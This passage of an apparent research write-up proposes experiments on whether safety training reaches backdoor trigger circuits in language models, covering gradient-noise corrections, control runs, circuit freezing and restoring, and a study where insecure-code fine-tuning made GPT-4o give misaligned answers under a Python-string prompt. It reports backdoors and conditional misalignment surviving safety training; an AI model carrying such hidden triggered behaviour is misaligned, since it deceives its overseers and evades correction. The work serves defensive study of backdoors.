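When we square the length of $\hat g$ and average over many batches, the cross terms vanish, because the $X_i$ are independent and average to zero. This leaves

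$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 = \|G\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the per-example gradients, summed over the component's parameters. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, use the same scaling of noise with batch size to predict how large a batch is worth using.

If the true gradient is zero, the total variance is 4 and the batch size is 64, the expected squared norm is 4/64 = 0.0625, so the measured norm is about 0.25. Noise can also hide a real difference. If two components each have a variance of 4 and their true norms are 0.05 and 0.10, the measured norms are about 0.255 and 0.269, so a twofold difference appears as a difference of only 6 percent.

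Noise moves the weights much less than a steady gradient of the same measured size. Over 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, a constant gradient of 0.25 moves a component by $250\eta$. Independent noise with a typical norm of 0.25 moves it by only about $8\eta$, because most of the steps cancel.

The formula needs a correction when the dataset is small and the program draws each batch without replacement. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) multiplies the noise term by $(N-B)/(N-1)$ for a dataset of $N$ examples and a batch size of $B$. With 100 examples, as in Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning, and a batch size of 64, the correction lowers the noise floor from 0.25 to about 0.15.

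Splitting each batch in half removes the bias. If $\hat g_a$ and $\hat g_b$ are the gradients from the two halves, their errors are independent, so

$$\mathbb{E}\langle \hat g_a, \hat g_b \rangle = \|G\|^2.$$

In the example, each half has 32 examples and a gradient norm of about 0.35, but the inner product of the two gradients averages to 0. A single inner product can be negative, so researchers should average over many batches before taking the square root. If the weights change much over those batches, researchers should measure at a saved checkpoint instead.

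An equivalent method compares two batch sizes:

$$\|G\|^2 \approx \frac{B_{\text{big}}\|\hat g_{\text{big}}\|^2 - B_{\text{small}}\|\hat g_{\text{small}}\|^2}{B_{\text{big}} - B_{\text{small}}}.$$

With batches of 64 and 32, the expected squared norms in the example are 0.0625 and 0.125, and the formula gives (4 − 4)/32 = 0. According to *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024), making the small batch smaller reduces the error for the same number of examples. The method adds little computation when several processors share the training, because each one already computes a gradient on its own part of the batch. In GRPO, all responses to one prompt must stay in the same half, since their scores depend on a shared average.

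These corrections become more important as training goes on. *OpenGNS* (2026) describes the ratio $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\|G\|^2$ as a measure of noise relative to signal. For the component with a true norm of 0.05, this ratio is 1,600, so it would take a batch of 1,600 examples for the signal to equal the noise. McCandlish and colleagues found that this noise scale grows as the loss falls, so uncorrected norms may be mostly noise late in safety training. Zhu, Wei and colleagues used a single batch of images, so noise could also explain some of the similarity they found between backdoor neurons and others.

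The zero-gradient claim is easier to test, because a component that receives no gradient from any example also has no variance between examples, so the norm of its batch gradient should be exactly zero. Any norm too large to be arithmetic error would refute the claim, even if it came entirely from differences between examples.

### Controls

The test requires at least three training runs for each backdoored model. One uses safety data without the trigger. Another uses neutral text without the trigger, to measure how much gradient the circuit receives from training in general. The third adds the trigger to some of the safety prompts and keeps safe responses as the targets.

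Training with the trigger must produce a clear gradient signal in the circuit. If it doesn't, the researchers have probably picked the wrong components or made a logging mistake, and they can't interpret a low gradient in the other runs. The prompts must also satisfy the backdoor's whole condition, which for Kim and colleagues' inserted key includes both the trigger and a request for code.

Researchers should repeat every run with several seeds, changing the order of the data each time. They should also plant the same backdoor several times, because two planting runs could produce different circuits and trigger heads in the same model are not independent results.

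### Freezing and restoring the circuit

Gradient measurements can't establish whether changes to the circuit caused the behavior to disappear. Three further runs would test this:

1. Freeze the trigger circuit during safety training.
2. Freeze a matched set of components instead.
3. Train everything, then restore the circuit's original weights.

Suppose ordinary safety training lowers attack success from 100 to 10 percent. If attack success only falls to 90 percent with the circuit frozen, but falls to 12 percent with the matched set frozen, then removing the behavior depended on changes to the circuit. If it falls to 10 percent in both cases, changes elsewhere were enough. Restoring the circuit's original weights after ordinary training tests whether those weight changes are still needed to keep the behavior from returning.

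Freezing the circuit and restoring its weights may give different results, because training can remove the behavior in another way when the circuit is frozen, and restored weights may no longer work with the layers around them. Researchers should also measure the difference in raw scores between the harmful and safe responses, because attack success can stay at 100 percent while the backdoor weakens.

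*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a precedent for comparing the effects of freezing different parts of a model, though it concerns backdoors. Freezing five layers identified as critical made a backdoor harder to plant than freezing non-critical layers did.

An experiment in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that restoring weights can fail to remove a behavior if the circuit is incomplete. Khilar identified trigger words in small language models from unusual weight changes in certain layers, mostly early ones. Resetting all of those weights to their pre-backdoor values still left attack success at 97 percent. No block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, and removing the backdoor required resetting the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. In another model, the trigger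 was still readable from the weights after the backdoor had stopped working. The weights with the clearest trace of a trigger are therefore not always the ones that produce the behavior.

If a backdoor fully survives safety training, researchers can learn little from freezing and restoring. They can instead freeze the circuit while training the model on examples that contain the trigger. Removing the backdoor should then take longer than it does when a matched set of components is frozen, unless other components can easily do the same job.

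### Why adapters need separate treatment

The main experiment should train all the weights. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) train only an added product $BA$, so the original matrix $W$ doesn't change in any component, whether or not the component belongs to a trigger circuit. Under LoRA, the meaningful displacement is the change in $W + BA$.

An adapter's gradient is also different from the one that full training would produce. If $G_W$ is the gradient on the combined matrix, then, apart from a constant,

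$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = G_W A^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^\top G_W.$$

Training usually starts with $B = 0$, so the first gradient on $A$ is zero. The gradient on $B$ includes only the directions that $A$ projects onto. If those are 64 random perpendicular directions out of 4,096, the gradient on $B$ captures on average 1/64 of the squared norm of $G_W$, which makes its norm about one eighth as large. All the heads in a layer may also share one $A$, so its gradient can't be attributed to any single head. Researchers who have to use adapters can compute $G_W$ for measurement without updating $W$.

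### What each account predicts

There are four main accounts of what safety training might do to a trigger circuit. Two of them, *untouched* and *suppressed elsewhere*, were already applied to the sleeper agents. The third, *small gradient everywhere*, is saturation. In the fourth, *touched but preserved*, the circuit receives ordinary gradient but keeps its function. The table compares the circuit with matched components, using gradients corrected for noise.

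| Measurement | Untouched | Touched but preserved | Suppressed elsewhere | Small gradient everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered behavior | Survives | Survives | Weakens or disappears | Survives |
| Gradient norm | Much lower in the circuit | Similar | Could be low or ordinary | Low in both |
| 32-bit displacement | Mostly weight decay | Similar | Could be low or ordinary | Usually small in both, but Adam can enlarge it |
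| Circuit's total $C_c$ | Near zero | Near zero or positive | Near zero, with negative totals elsewhere | Near zero |
| True Fisher information on safety prompts | Much lower in the circuit | Similar | Could be low or ordinary | Similar |
| Patching the circuit's activations | Same effect as before | Same effect as before | Works in the original model, weaker in the trained one | Same effect as before |
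| Freezing the circuit | No difference | Little difference | Behavior still disappears | No difference |
| Restoring its weights | No difference | Little difference | Behavior stays suppressed | No difference |
| Gradient on safety data that the model fits poorly | Stays low in the circuit | Rises in both | Could stay low or rise | Rises in both |

The last row distinguishes an untouched circuit from a well-fitted model, and pirate answers would be convenient data for it. No single row identifies suppression, because a suppressed circuit could receive a gradient of any size. If the backdoor survives safety training only when the circuit is frozen, none of the four accounts is right, and training probably removed the backdoor by changing the circuit itself.

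### Planted backdoors and dispositions that arise in training

A planted backdoor is an imperfect substitute for a disposition that arose in training, such as the deception discussed in *Training Trace Priors*. The backdoor's trigger is often a rare string, and thousands of examples may link it to one fixed response. A disposition that arose in training would more likely depend on a broad condition, such as whether a situation looks like a test. Because the model would check for that condition on ordinary prompts, the components involved would probably receive some gradient.

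In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a case between the two. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The researchers had chosen the harmful data, but no training example linked this format to misaligned answers on other topics.

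They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples. The chat training reduced misaligned answers under the coding prompt to 0.41 percent, and there were almost none without that prompt. The prompt still had an effect, but a very small one, whereas several planted backdoors kept working almost every time after training that didn't include their triggers. The models and training differ, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that results for a rare trigger string may overstate how well other conditional behaviors survive.

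A rare-string backdoor is close to the best case for the locality argument. If its circuit gets as much gradient as matched components, the argument is unlikely to hold for broader conditions. A finding that the circuit gets almost no gradient may apply only to rare strings.

The same measurements would work on a model with incidental conditional misalignment, and Dubiński and colleagues also found the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has public weights. Finding the circuit would be harder because a prompt that asks for a Python string differs from an ordinary one in ways unrelated to misalignment. Patching would therefore also pick up the components that handle code formatting. Running the same patches in a copy of the model that was never trained on insecure code would help identify those components.
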